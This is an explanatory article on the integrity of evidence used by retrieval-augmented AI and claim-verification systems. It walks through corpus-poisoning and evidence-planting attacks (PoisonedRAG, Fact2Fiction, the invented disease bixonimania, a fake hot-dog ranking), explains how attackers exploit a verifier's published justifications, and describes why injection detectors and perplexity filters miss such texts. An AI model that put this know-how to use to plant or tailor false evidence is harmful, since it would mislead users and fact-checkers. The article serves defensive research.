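# Protecting the evidence that AI retrieval and claim-verification systems rely on: fabricated, spoofed and outdated sources

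## How AI systems use evidence, and what integrity means

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents fetched for that question and placed in its input. A claim-verification system takes a statement, retrieves evidence about it and returns a verdict, usually with a written justification. Developers turned to retrieval because a model's training stops at some date and covers obscure topics thinly, while a search can find newer material. But a system that uses retrieval depends on its evidence corpus, the collection of documents it searches, which may be a fixed archive, a company's files or the open web. If a document in the corpus is forged, swapped or out of date, the model can reason correctly and still give a wrong answer.

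Research on automated fact-checking has mostly set this dependence aside. Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021) observed in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* that most systems assume a trusted source such as Wikipedia, so "veracity" means coherence with that source. They preferred the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because the systems often do not assess the evidence itself.

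### One claim, from statement to verdict

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) made up the claim "The founder of Acme was born in France" for *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, a study of where verification systems lose accuracy. Verifying the claim requires combining three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France.

Many systems begin by splitting the claim into pieces. The checklist in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) requires each piece to be one complete sentence with one verifiable proposition, clear enough that a reader could find evidence without the original context. "She was born in France" fails this test unless "she" is replaced with a name, such as "Mira", which a search must first find. Some systems therefore search in steps, using each answer in the next query.

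Splitting a claim also makes the verdict more informative. *GPE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for fact-checking with planted evidence, uses the claim that Tim Cook steps down as head of Apple and then succeeds Sam Altman at OpenAI. Evidence may support one half and contradict the other, and a single label of "half true" doesn't show which half is supported. However, the extra steps can reduce performance. When Pavlíček and colleagues ran a step-by-step procedure on a small model of 9 billion parameters, it scored 14 to 23 percentage points below a single search with the whole claim, partly because it often failed to finish.

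Next comes the search. A program cuts the corpus into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 of them in the system of Pavlíček and colleagues). Training pushes texts on similar matters towards vectors that point in similar directions. The program converts the query in the same way and scores each passage by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

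Here q is the query's vector and d is the passage's vector. q · d is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖q‖ and ‖d‖ are their lengths. If each vector has only two numbers, for example, q = (3, 4) and d = (4, 3) score 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A passage at (8, 6) is twice as long but also scores 0.96, because the score depends only on direction. A passage at (4, −3) is at a right angle to the query and scores 0. The program sorts the passages by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

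An older method, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the query. Hybrid systems run both searches and merge the two lists, for instance by giving a passage 1 / (60 + rank) points from each list it appears in. One query may not be enough under either method. For example, the passage about Alder shares no content word with the Acme claim except the name of the country.

The cosine formula has no term for truth, date or authorship. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) took documents that support a statement and had a language model rewrite only the supporting words so that each edited copy supports the opposite, which gave about 63,000 pairs. On the pairs where the edit changed less than 2% of the text, two embedding retrievers scored the original above its contradiction in 58% and 56% of cases, where chance would give 50%. BM25, which counts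 words, did so in 84%. It can't detect truth either, but exact matching often picks up markers such as "no evidence of" that embeddings blur, as *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) points out. Embedding scores can also change when the meaning stays the same. When Wu (2025), in *Fact or Facsimile?*, had true statements reworded without changing their meaning, more than two-thirds of the embedding models' previously correct choices became wrong.

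Only a few passages reach the model that gives the verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues gave their model at most eight passages, totalling no more than 16,000 characters. The model returned one of four verdicts (supported, refuted, not enough information, conflicting evidence), marked each passage as for or against the claim, and added a justification. Fixed rules then checked the reply. For example, a verdict of "supported" needed at least one passage that the model had marked as supporting, with a confidence of 0.6 or more; otherwise the program changed the verdict to "not enough information".

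The system can reach a wrong verdict even when its evidence is correct and complete. One test claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country. The search found the sentence that refutes it, and the model's written reasoning ended in "refuted", but the verdict field of the same reply contained "supported". The system's rules found no supporting passage and changed the result to "not enough information", which was also wrong. In one comparison, 33 of the 34 claims that the system wrongly left undecided had the complete reference evidence in the evidence packet. Protecting the evidence removes one cause of wrong verdicts, but final accuracy alone does not show which errors have that cause.

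A justification deserves the same caution. A system may write it before the verdict, with it, after it or in a separate process, according to *Automated Justification Production for Claim Veracity in Fact Checking* (2024), and in a separate process nothing ensures that the explanation reflects the actual grounds for the verdict. Ullrich and Drchal (2025) give an example from their own system in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8*. The claim was that France had cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistanis and deported 118. In its reasoning, the model found these figures in none of the ten retrieved sources, yet it returned "refuted" with the highest possible score. Whatever the correct verdict was, the absence of the figures from those sources did not contradict the claim.

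### Answering a question instead of judging a claim

RAG question-answering works in almost the same way as claim verification. Ullrich and Drchal describe their system, which won a 2025 fact-checking competition, as a simple RAG pipeline. It retrieves the 40 nearest passages, keeps ten that differ from one another, and passes them to a model in a single call.

Claim-verification and question-answering systems differ in how they search and what they can report. A verifier searches with the words of the claim, so pages that repeat a false claim tend to rank well. A question-answering system searches with a question, which usually contains no candidate answer. A verifier can label a claim as refuted or as lacking evidence, and many verifiers look for evidence on both sides. A plain question-answering system writes prose from the documents it retrieved, and it has no fixed way to report that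 they are contradictory or irrelevant unless its designers add one. A bad document can change a verifier's verdict, while a question-answering system may repeat the document's content as its answer.

Schlichtkrull (2025) argued in *Attacks by Content* that AI agents which act on retrieved documents should borrow the steps of fact-checking and add source criticism, which the standard pipeline lacks. Source criticism means deciding which sources deserve trust before weighing what they contain.

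### Five properties of a piece of evidence

"Reliable" is too loose a term because it covers at least five properties. A document is authentic if the source it names issued it. It is unaltered if its text has not changed since it was issued. It is current if its content applies at the time of the question, regardless of when it was published. It is independent of another document if neither takes its claim from the other and they do not both take it from a common origin. It is true if what it says about the world is correct.

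In computer security, "integrity" normally means only that data has not been altered. For evidence, it must also cover authenticity, currency and independence, which are facts about a document's history that someone can, at least in principle, record and check. Whether the document's claims are true depends on the world, so a record of where it came from cannot settle that. Wang and colleagues come close to this distinction when they write that retrieved documents may differ in "quality, provenance, recency, and independence".

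Four invented documents show how the properties come apart. Suppose the claim is that Northmoor Hospital treats a certain skin infection with a five-day course of antibiotics. This is correct: the hospital's 2024 guideline sets five days, and the wards follow it. A search returns these documents alongside the guideline:

- the hospital's latest annual report, compiled from ward records, which gives seven days because a clerk misread a column;
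- a stored copy of the 2024 guideline in which someone has changed "five" to "fifteen";
- the hospital's 2019 guideline, which set ten days and which the 2024 edition replaced;
- a health website's machine-written digest of the 2024 guideline, which correctly gives five days.

| Document | Authentic | Unaltered | Current | Independent of the 2024 guideline | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
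| Changed copy | In origin | No | Yes, as an edition | No | Not since the change |
| 2019 guideline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Not since 2024 |
| Digest | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Authentication would not catch the clerk's error in the annual report. A digital signature proves who issued a text, so the report would still pass verification. Authenticity and freedom from alteration also need separate names. The hospital did issue the guideline in the changed copy, but with a different number, whereas a notice forged under the hospital's name would have a false origin even if nobody altered it afterwards. An altered text can also be true, as a stored copy of the annual report would be if a librarian corrected the clerk's seven to five.

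Whether the 2019 guideline is true depends on the question. It is excellent evidence of what Northmoor prescribed in 2020, but bad evidence of what it prescribes now.

Counting the digest as a second source would be a mistake, even though the digest itself is not at fault. If the packet contains both the guideline and the digest, a system that tallies agreement finds two documents in favour of five days, but both rest on one decision by one hospital. The digest would also repeat any misprint in the guideline. Some systems already have a rule about independence. The verification instructions in *DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, call for two or more independent web pages, or failing that, at least one from an official body. They also let a single relevant page decide the matter when no other page mentions the claim, which gives a single planted page a good deal of weight.

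### Injected, substituted and outdated evidence

Evidence fails in three main ways, which differ in what an attacker or an accident has to control.

Injected evidence is a fabricated or misleading document placed where a system will retrieve it. Anyone who can add to the corpus, for instance by publishing a web page or saving a file in a shared folder, can plant it without breaking into a genuine source. The document enters before the search begins and has an effect only if it ranks high enough to reach the packet. It may carry hidden instructions to the model (prompt injection) or false information (an attack by content). It may be authentic in the sense that it comes from its stated author, as when a blogger lies under his own name. Injected evidence is often malicious but need not be. Schlichtkrull's classification of false documents includes rumours and satire, which are not written to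 deceive.

Substituted evidence is content that differs from what the named source published, or from what other readers see at the same address. To substitute evidence deliberately, someone must control a point between the source and the model: the website, a look-alike address, the stored copy, or the server that decides which page each visitor receives. Substitution can also happen by accident, as when a faulty conversion drops a "not". The system takes in the wrong text when it fetches or stores it, and then gives that text whatever trust it places in the named source.

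False documents seem to mislead verification systems more when they resemble trusted ones, even if no one has broken into a trusted source. Wang and colleagues compared invented documents with genuine ones in which they had changed a decisive name, figure or date, and measured the accuracy of four verification methods on two models. When they replaced all three documents given to the system, average accuracy was 9.2% with the edited documents and about 12% with each of two kinds of invented ones. Averaged across different numbers of replaced documents, the gap was wider, at 19.4% for edited documents against 25.9% and 24.3% for invented ones. They ran each configuration once, so the ranking is better supported than the exact differences.

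Outdated evidence is a genuine document whose content no longer applies when someone asks the question. The document can sit in the corpus for years without harm until the rule or fact it describes changes. It can then cause errors in ranking, where it competes with its replacement, and in reading, where the model has to judge whether it still applies.

Surveys of attacks tend to leave out outdated evidence. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides threats to evidence into manipulated content, poisoned corpora and manipulated retrieval, all of which require someone to tamper with something, whereas evidence can become outdated without any tampering. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) gives the example of *Chevron*, the American doctrine under which courts deferred to federal agencies for four decades until the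 Supreme Court overruled it in 2024. A careful explanation of *Chevron* from 2020 is still authentic and unaltered, and was correct when written, but it misleads a reader who asks about the law today. Unless the corpus records a validity interval, the period during which a statement applies, there may be no sign in the text that the law has changed.

Ordinary retrieval can rank an outdated version of a source above the current one. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) explains that successive versions of a legal article have similar embeddings because they share most of their words. *StaleBench* (2026), a benchmark for the memory stores of AI agents, finds the same effect in similarity scores. The query and every stored version of a fact mention the same subject, and this overlap dominates the cosine similarity, so noise determines the order of the versions. On real data, the current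 version ranked first in only 46% of cases. Each revision lowers the odds further because it adds another old version that competes with the current one.

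## Fabricated evidence planted to mislead a verifier

Injected evidence can mislead a model through hidden instructions (prompt injection) or through false or slanted statements alone. Schlichtkrull calls the second method an attack by content.

He contrasts two messages that a seller of airline tickets might leave for AI agents to find. Both offer tickets at £100. The first is an instruction to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. The second promises to refund 90% of the price after three days, and its wording is the same whether or not the promise is honest. An agent looking for a cheap fare should accept the offer if the promise is honest, but will lose its user's money if it is a lie.

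*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) explains that prompt injection is possible because many applications combine the developer's instructions and third-party text in a single input, with no reliable way to keep them apart. Defences try to separate the two. According to *Voluntary Servitude* (2026), they treat the attack as a command, and either train the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text or check its internal activations for signs of injection. Schlichtkrull argues that such defences can't stop an attack by content, which contains no command to detect. A false statement also usually reads like a true one. Even a system that perfectly separated instructions from data would correctly classify the false statement as data and still use it.

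### Testing the argument

Schlichtkrull gave 19 language models 60 invented cases. In each, a research agent had found a deceptive document and had to decide whether to include it in a summary for its user. Individual models passed on between 61.7% and 98.3% of the documents, with an average of 88.6%. The models passed on 99.5% of the fake charities and 71.4% of the financial scams, the lowest rate of any type. All the documents were deceptive, so a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. The experiment shows that models readily accept false content, but Schlichtkrull ran no injection detectors, so he supports his claim about them only by argument.

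*Confidently Wrong* (2026) ran three detectors on documents containing a hidden instruction in harmless-sounding words. These were genuine prompt injections, yet the detectors gave them average scores of 0.070, 0.005 and 0.003, which amounts to no alarm. Two of the three responded mainly to how harmful the hidden text sounded. A page that merely states a wrong date would give these detectors even less to detect, but this is an inference, because the tested documents did contain commands.

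Another option is to ask the model to be suspicious. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) tested this with AI agents that consult knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between entities. In a realistic tool-using set-up, the agents caught 96.7% to 100% of the corrupted cases when a follow-up question named the exact kind of tampering. But every model rejected sound data as often as corrupted data when the question asked only whether they had any concerns about the evidence.

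Schlichtkrull proposes bringing in outside evidence. When he gave the models a sentence refuting the document, the share they passed on fell to between 3.3% and 76.7%, depending on the model. A critical note about the source lowered it to between 0% and 50%, and the two together to between 0% and 31.7%. But he supplied the corrections himself, and a working agent would have to find them. He notes that the best fact-checking systems of the time judged only 60% to 65% of real-world claims correctly. When these systems search for corrections, they can also retrieve planted documents, so they can be misled in the same way.

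### Reaching the packet and changing the verdict

To mislead a verifier, a planted document must appear in the search results and then move the model towards the attacker's answer. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) called these the retrieval condition and the generation condition, and showed what happens when a text meets only one of them.

They used a question-answering system that searched 2.7 million Wikipedia passages and read the five nearest to each question. For each of 100 target questions, they planted five texts:

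| Planted text | Share of planted texts that the search returned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question itself, with no answer | 100% | 3% |
| Text optimised to sway the model, without regard to the search | 0% | 2% |
| A fluent false passage | 48% | 69% |
| A false passage adapted to match the question | 96% | 97% |

The attacks in the first two rows fail for opposite reasons. The third row shows that an ordinary lie is already fairly effective. On another question set, HotpotQA, the search returned 99% of the unadapted false passages and all the attacks succeeded, so adapting the passages to match the question gained nothing. A false page that is plainly about its subject may meet both conditions even if its author has no technical skill.

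The second condition is stricter for a claim-verification system because the planted text has to push the verdict towards one particular wrong label, as Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) point out in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*. The way a page presents a false claim may help it do this. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) keeps the claim fixed and varies the page around it. At the lowest level, a personal post asserts the claim without support. At the next, the claim appears in a guide or review. At the highest, an official-looking page backs it with ratings, certificates, reports and user feedback. All of that support comes from the attacker, so it isn't independent, but an agent has to look beyond the page to find that out.

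### Early attacks on evidence

*Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2023) presents the first broad taxonomy of attacks on the evidence of fact-checking systems. It classifies attacks by their aim, the changes the attacker can make, and the tools and knowledge the attacker needs. The aim may be camouflage, which hides the relevant evidence so that the system can't reach a verdict, or planting, which introduces misleading evidence so that it reaches the wrong one.

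They tested camouflage and planting on FEVER, a collection of about 185,000 claims written from Wikipedia, with a verifier that read at most five sentences per claim. One form of camouflage replaced letters in the key sentences with characters that look the same to a person. Accuracy on true claims fell from 89.0% to 39.7% when the altered sentences replaced the originals, but only to 88.3% when the originals stayed in place. Planting worked almost as well with the originals still present. Sentences rewritten to agree with a false claim lowered accuracy on false claims from 71.2% to 49.2% when they replaced the originals and to 51.2% when they were added beside them. Camouflage is therefore a form of substituted evidence and requires control over the genuine text, while planting works for anyone who can add to the evidence collection.

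A single added sentence could reduce the verifier's accuracy on false claims to 44%, and rewording the claim afterwards didn't help. Making true claims look false was harder. Abdelnabi and Fritz wrote counterclaims for 150 true claims and generated evidence to support the counterclaims, but the verifier often still labelled the original claims "supported" even when the planted sentences contradicted them. It seems to have given too much weight to any sentence that agreed with the claim, which makes it easier for an attacker to get a false claim confirmed than a true one rejected.

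A year later, *PoisonedRAG* applied planting to systems built on large language models. Zou and colleagues planted five passages per question in collections of between 2.7 and 8.8 million passages, with Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model. They reported attack success rates of 97%, 99% and 91% on three question sets. Before the attack, the system had answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly.

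The contrast between five passages and several million is less striking given that the model read only five passages, of which 89% to 100% were planted. It therefore seldom had much genuine evidence to weigh against the false claim. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), a study of AI agents for computer security, concludes that many such attacks succeed because nothing contradicts the false text, not because the text is especially plausible. The share of planted documents among the passages the model reads therefore matters more than their share of the collection. The *GPE* benchmark varies the share among the passages read to measure how accuracy declines.

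Later work makes the 90% figure look more alarming in some ways and less in others. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one planted text per question and still reported better results than earlier attacks. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that the 13 attacks they compared worked well on the standard question sets but much less well on expanded versions. More elaborate RAG designs, including ones that search repeatedly, remained vulnerable. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) catalogued 53 attacks across the whole fact-checking process. According to Qazi and colleagues, fewer than a quarter of these had a matching defence.

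### Fact2Fiction: an attack on systems that split claims

*FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) attacked two verifiers that plan their own searches. InFact, which won a 2024 fact-checking competition, breaks a claim into sub-questions, searches for evidence on each, answers them and combines the answers into a verdict. DEFAME searches in several rounds without listing sub-questions, and revises its plan as evidence comes in. For comparison, the researchers included a simple system that searches once, using the claim itself as the query. The verifiers ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, which also wrote the planted texts.

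The claims came from AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real statements that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined. Each claim has its own store of evidence collected through Google Search, with an average of 823 items in this experiment. He and colleagues attacked only claims that a system had correctly judged supported or refuted before the attack, which left 269 for DEFAME, 274 for InFact and 265 for the simple system. An attack succeeded only if it changed the verdict from "supported" to "refuted" or the other way round.

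The attacker in this experiment can't see the system's design, models or search program, but can submit a claim, as any user could, and read the verdict and justification. The attacker can also add short texts to the claim's store, but can't delete anything from it.

#### Why splitting a claim helps, and how the attack responds

One of the claims was that Sean Connery had written a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. *PoisonedRAG* targets the whole claim, so it produces texts such as a report that Connery's friends confirm the letter. A system that splits the claim into sub-questions may search for what kind of source first published the story. The planted texts don't address that question, so the search is unlikely to return them and instead finds that the story came from Scoopertino, a satirical website about Apple. One correct answer like this can show that the claim is false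 even if planted texts have corrupted the answers to other sub-questions. With the largest standard number of planted texts, *PoisonedRAG* reversed 57.4% of the simple system's verdicts, but only 42.4% of DEFAME's and 45.3% of InFact's.

Fact2Fiction copies the way a verifier splits a claim into sub-questions. A language model divides the claim into up to ten likely sub-questions and plans false answers that agree with one another. In a second step, the method writes texts that support each answer and fits them to the searches the verifier will probably run. The attacker doesn't need the verifier's own list of sub-questions, and the method also worked on DEFAME, which has no such list.

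The justification helps the attacker in two further ways. First, it reveals which reason to contradict. Suppose a system has refuted the claim that New Zealand's new Food Bill bans gardening, and has explained that people may still grow food for themselves and trade it. A lie about strict registration rules for sharing and trading food would contradict this reason more directly than a general lie that the bill restricts gardening. Second, the justification shows which sub-questions mattered. In this example, the verdict depended on the text of the bill rather than public reaction to it, so an attacker who could plant only a few texts would make most of them about what the bill says.

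#### Results

He and colleagues varied the number of planted texts from 1% to 8% of the honest items in the store. The percentages in the table are attack success rates, and the numbers of texts are averages.

| System | Attack | 1% (about 8 texts) | 2% (about 16) | 4% (about 33) | 8% (about 66) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME | PoisonedRAG | 33.5% | 40.9% | 45.0% | 42.4% |
| DEFAME | Fact2Fiction | 42.4% | 52.0% | 58.4% | 63.6% |
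| InFact | PoisonedRAG | 35.8% | 43.1% | 42.3% | 45.3% |
| InFact | Fact2Fiction | 46.0% | 54.5% | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Simple | PoisonedRAG | 42.4% | 49.4% | 54.7% | 57.4% |
| Simple | Fact2Fiction | 43.4% | 53.2% | 66.0% | 65.7% |

Fact2Fiction's headline gain over *PoisonedRAG*, 8.9 to 21.2 percentage points, is for DEFAME. On InFact, the gain is 10.2 to 14.6 points. On the simple system, which doesn't split claims, it is only one point at the smallest budget, which would be expected if the advantage comes largely from imitating the splitting. *PoisonedRAG* also stops improving early against DEFAME and InFact. Even when He and colleagues raised its budget to 16%, it did only about as well as Fact2Fiction did with 2% on DEFAME and 1% on InFact.

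Counting only reversals understates the damage, because an attack can also change a correct verdict to "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". If these changes also count as failures, Fact2Fiction corrupted 55.8% of DEFAME's verdicts and 65.3% of InFact's at the 1% budget.

These results also show the two conditions. At 1%, planted texts made up nearly the same share of what DEFAME retrieved under both attacks, 64.8% for Fact2Fiction and 65.6% for *PoisonedRAG*. Fact2Fiction's reversal rate was still 8.9 percentage points higher, so its texts must have been more persuasive once retrieved. Retrieving mostly genuine documents is evidently not enough to protect a verdict, since Fact2Fiction reversed 46.0% of InFact's verdicts when only about a quarter of the retrieved items were planted.

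The experiment also bears on Schlichtkrull's argument because it included simple prompt injection, in which the planted text told the model what verdict to give. At a budget of 1%, this reversed 19.3% of DEFAME's verdicts and 16.1% of InFact's, less than half the rates Fact2Fiction achieved with false statements alone. Larger budgets barely increased these rates. A more carefully designed injection might do better, but blocking every hidden command in this test would have stopped only one of the weaker attacks.

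The attack's success depended heavily on the models used. When Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek-V3 replaced GPT-4o-mini in DEFAME, the success rate at the 1% budget fell from 42.4% to 24.4% and 25.5%, respectively, but at the 8% budget it was still about 46% for both. When the attacker used a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, to write the texts, success against the original DEFAME rose to 50.9% at 1% and 70.6% at 8%. These are older models, and the rates shouldn't be read as estimates for current ones. Wei and colleagues argue that a better model alone won't secure this kind of verifier, since an attacker can also target its planning, searches, tools and method of combining answers. The results at the 8% budget are consistent with that argument.

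#### Defences

He et al. tried three defences. The first reworded the claim before checking it, so that texts prepared for the original wording would match less well. At the 1% budget, this lowered Fact2Fiction's success from 42.4% to 39.4% on DEFAME and from 46.0% to 39.4% on InFact.

The second defence assumed that planted texts tend to resemble one another. A program sorted the embeddings of the retrieved items into two groups and discarded the more tightly packed group as suspect. This cut *PoisonedRAG*'s success rate to 10.0% on DEFAME and 13.9% on InFact. Fact2Fiction's texts are more varied because they answer different sub-questions, and its success rates were still 26.0% and 26.6%. The defence removed about two-fifths of the successful attacks, so the researchers' description of current defences as ineffective is too strong for this one. But the systems still gave some kind of wrong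 verdict on about 47% of the claims.

The third defence was a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Garbled text or an instruction in an odd place tends to score high. Fact2Fiction's texts had a similar range of scores to the genuine evidence, so no threshold would have separated them well. This overlap is the study's most direct support for Schlichtkrull's view that a text's form doesn't reveal whether it is false.

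### Whether an attacker can add to the evidence

All these success rates apply only if the planted texts are already in the store. He and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that AVeriTeC's evidence comes from 397,491 web sources, including platforms where anyone can post. Zou and colleagues likewise cite an estimate that attackers could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, and mention employees who could add files to a company's private collection.

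In the Fact2Fiction experiment, the researchers put their fabricated texts directly into the evidence store for each claim. An outsider would have to publish about eight separate texts and get them past a search engine, which may never index them or may rank them too low to be collected. The experiment didn't measure how often that would work, so its results are best read as success rates for an attacker who already has access to the store. The overall risk also depends on how hard that access is to get. It will be lowest for a closed archive with controlled editing. For a live web search, it will depend on how much honest material exists on the subject.

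The attack also requires the system to check the same claim twice. After the first check, the attacker must obtain the justification and plant texts in response, and the system must then check the claim again with fresh evidence. A chatbot that searches anew for every user provides that second check, whereas a fact-checking service that stores its verdict shows later readers the original result.

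### What a verifier can safely explain

He and colleagues describe the use of justifications as a trade-off between transparency and security. To estimate the size of this trade-off, they removed parts of the attack one at a time. At the 1% budget, success fell by only 1.5 points on DEFAME and 2.6 on InFact when the attacker ignored the justification in choosing false answers. It fell by 7.8 and 12.4 points when the attacker spread the texts evenly over the sub-questions instead of favouring those that the justification stressed. At the 8% budget, an even spread reduced success by only 4.0 and 3.0 points, because there were enough texts to cover all the sub-questions.

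With few texts, most of the advantage comes from knowing what to target. Without this knowledge, Fact2Fiction reversed 34.6% of DEFAME's verdicts and 33.6% of InFact's at the 1% budget, about the same as *PoisonedRAG*, which doesn't use the justification. The 12.4-point figure may overstate how much publishing the justification helps an attacker, though, because the comparison was with spreading the texts evenly. An attacker who had only the claim could still guess that the text of a bill matters more than the public's reaction to it. On the other hand, the researchers never removed both uses of the justification together, and the combined effect could be larger than either alone.

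These results are a weak argument for hiding a verifier's explanations. An attacker who couldn't see the justification would still reverse about a third of the verdicts, given access to the evidence store, so hiding it would leave most of the problem in place. Readers would also lose their way of noticing that a verdict rests on a satirical website or an unknown page. Zou and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a long-standing rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its opponents know how it works. Schlichtkrull includes clear explanations among the steps an agent needs, citing research in which easily understood explanations made people less likely to over-rely on an AI system. Abdelnabi and Fritz caution that planted evidence may deceive the person who inspects it as well as the model, but they left measuring that effect to later work.

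A developer can publish part of a verifier's record and withhold the rest. Readers need the verdict, the sources with their dates, the passages that decided the matter and the main reason. They have much less use for the search queries, similarity scores and weights given to sub-questions, all of which would help an attacker. The queries are probably the most sensitive of these. Fitting the planted texts to guessed queries added 14.2 points on DEFAME and 12.1 on InFact at the 8% budget, and an attacker with a published list would not have to guess. The developer could give the full record to auditors. He and colleagues did not test partial disclosure, so its benefit is unknown, and any honest explanation would still reveal which reasons counted most.

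Publishing a justification also helps the defender, because texts planted in response to it must enter the evidence after it appears. A system that keeps its earlier evidence packets can therefore detect when a reversed verdict depends on newly arrived documents and send those cases to a person. It should rely on its own record of when it first fetched each document, because a planted page can carry a false date. Late arrival does not prove fabrication, since genuine corrections and new findings also arrive late.

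## False pages on the open web where little else exists

A data void is a subject on which few reliable pages exist, so a few bad ones dominate the search results. The idea comes from research on search engines. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) applies it to chatbots that search the web, which rely on whatever they can find when authoritative pages are missing. Unlike He and colleagues, who had to put their false texts directly into an evidence store, anyone with a website may get a similar result in a data void by publishing one page.

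### Why one page can decide an answer

A search program returns the pages that best match a query, even if none of them matches it well. Suppose it gives the model ten passages. For a question about a common eye infection, thousands of medical pages could supply those passages, and a single false page will supply one or two at most. For a question about a disease that a blogger made up last week, the blogger's page ranks first because no other page contains the name. The remaining passages come from pages on related subjects, such as eye strain, which don't contradict the blogger because their writers hadn't heard of the disease.

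The model then has only one account of the disease. Under the *DailyReport* rule for claims that only one page mentions, the blogger's statement would be sufficient evidence for the claim.

Some voids exist because a subject is new or obscure. A person can also create one by coining a name, which makes them the only source on it.

### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a condition called "bixonimania" in 2024 to show her students how text from the web reaches language models. Its supposed symptoms were sore eyes and discoloured eyelids, caused by blue light from screens. Her team published two blog posts, the first on 16 March, and then two papers, on 26 April and 6 May, on a preprint server, a site for studies that have not passed peer review.

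The papers contained obvious signs that they were fake, which she listed in an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", and his university and its city do not exist. According to the methods section, the whole paper was made up, including its 50 participants. The acknowledgements included thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. Anyone who read the papers or looked up the university could have found out that the papers were fake.

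Chatbots described bixonimania, an invented disease, as real. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which drew on a report in *Nature*, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" in April 2024. Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and OpenAI's ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of the questions named the disease, while others only described discoloured eyelids and blue light.

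Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to train models. However, the April answers came within about six weeks of the first blog post and before the second preprint. Training a model on new text and releasing it normally takes longer, so at least some of the answers probably came from live search. The source affects how quickly the error can be corrected, because a search engine can drop a false page at once, while a trained model may keep what it learned until its developer retrains or replaces it.

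When Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids to a chatbot, it first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. After she ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen, it suggested other conditions, such as hyperpigmentation, and reached bixonimania only at the end. The false page had little effect while real medical sources covered the question well, but each further detail moved the conversation closer to a topic with few other sources. The published accounts give examples of such answers but no error rate.

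The claim then entered a peer-reviewed journal, *Cureus*, on 27 November 2024. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes. In a passage on screen time, it described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition and cited one of the preprints. A system that counts sources would now find a journal article as well as a preprint, although the article took the claim from the preprint and added no evidence. Osmanovic Thunström said the citation made chatbots treat the disease as more real, but she gave no before-and-after figures.

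*Cureus* retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publication. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), gives the reason as three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and records that the authors disagree. *Nature* published its report on 7 April. The preprint server had removed both fake papers by mid-April, when Tangermann described the case in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*.

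Several chatbots began to give correct answers after the publicity. By then, a search for the name also returned articles explaining the hoax, so the correct answers are weak evidence that the chatbots have become better at judging a page that is the only source on its subject.

### The hot-dog ranking

Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, ran a simpler test in February 2026. He spent about 20 minutes writing an article titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" and published it on his personal website. He ranked himself first, citing an imaginary 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship, and listed some invented reporters and some real ones, who had given permission, below himself.

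Within a day, Gemini, ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews (the machine-written summaries above its search results) were repeating the ranking as fact. Only Anthropic's Claude did not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that search interest in the subject was flat, which made the subject easy to dominate. The test covered one trivial subject, and nobody has established why Claude resisted, so we can't use it to rank the systems by reliability.

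The answers soon diverged. On 24 February, The Donut's *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* (2026) reported that the trick still worked on AI Overviews. A day later, an anonymous reader commenting on Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) quoted an answer from xAI's Grok that called the article a deliberate fake and described the experiment. A single anonymous comment is weak evidence, but one would expect such an answer once news sites had covered the story.

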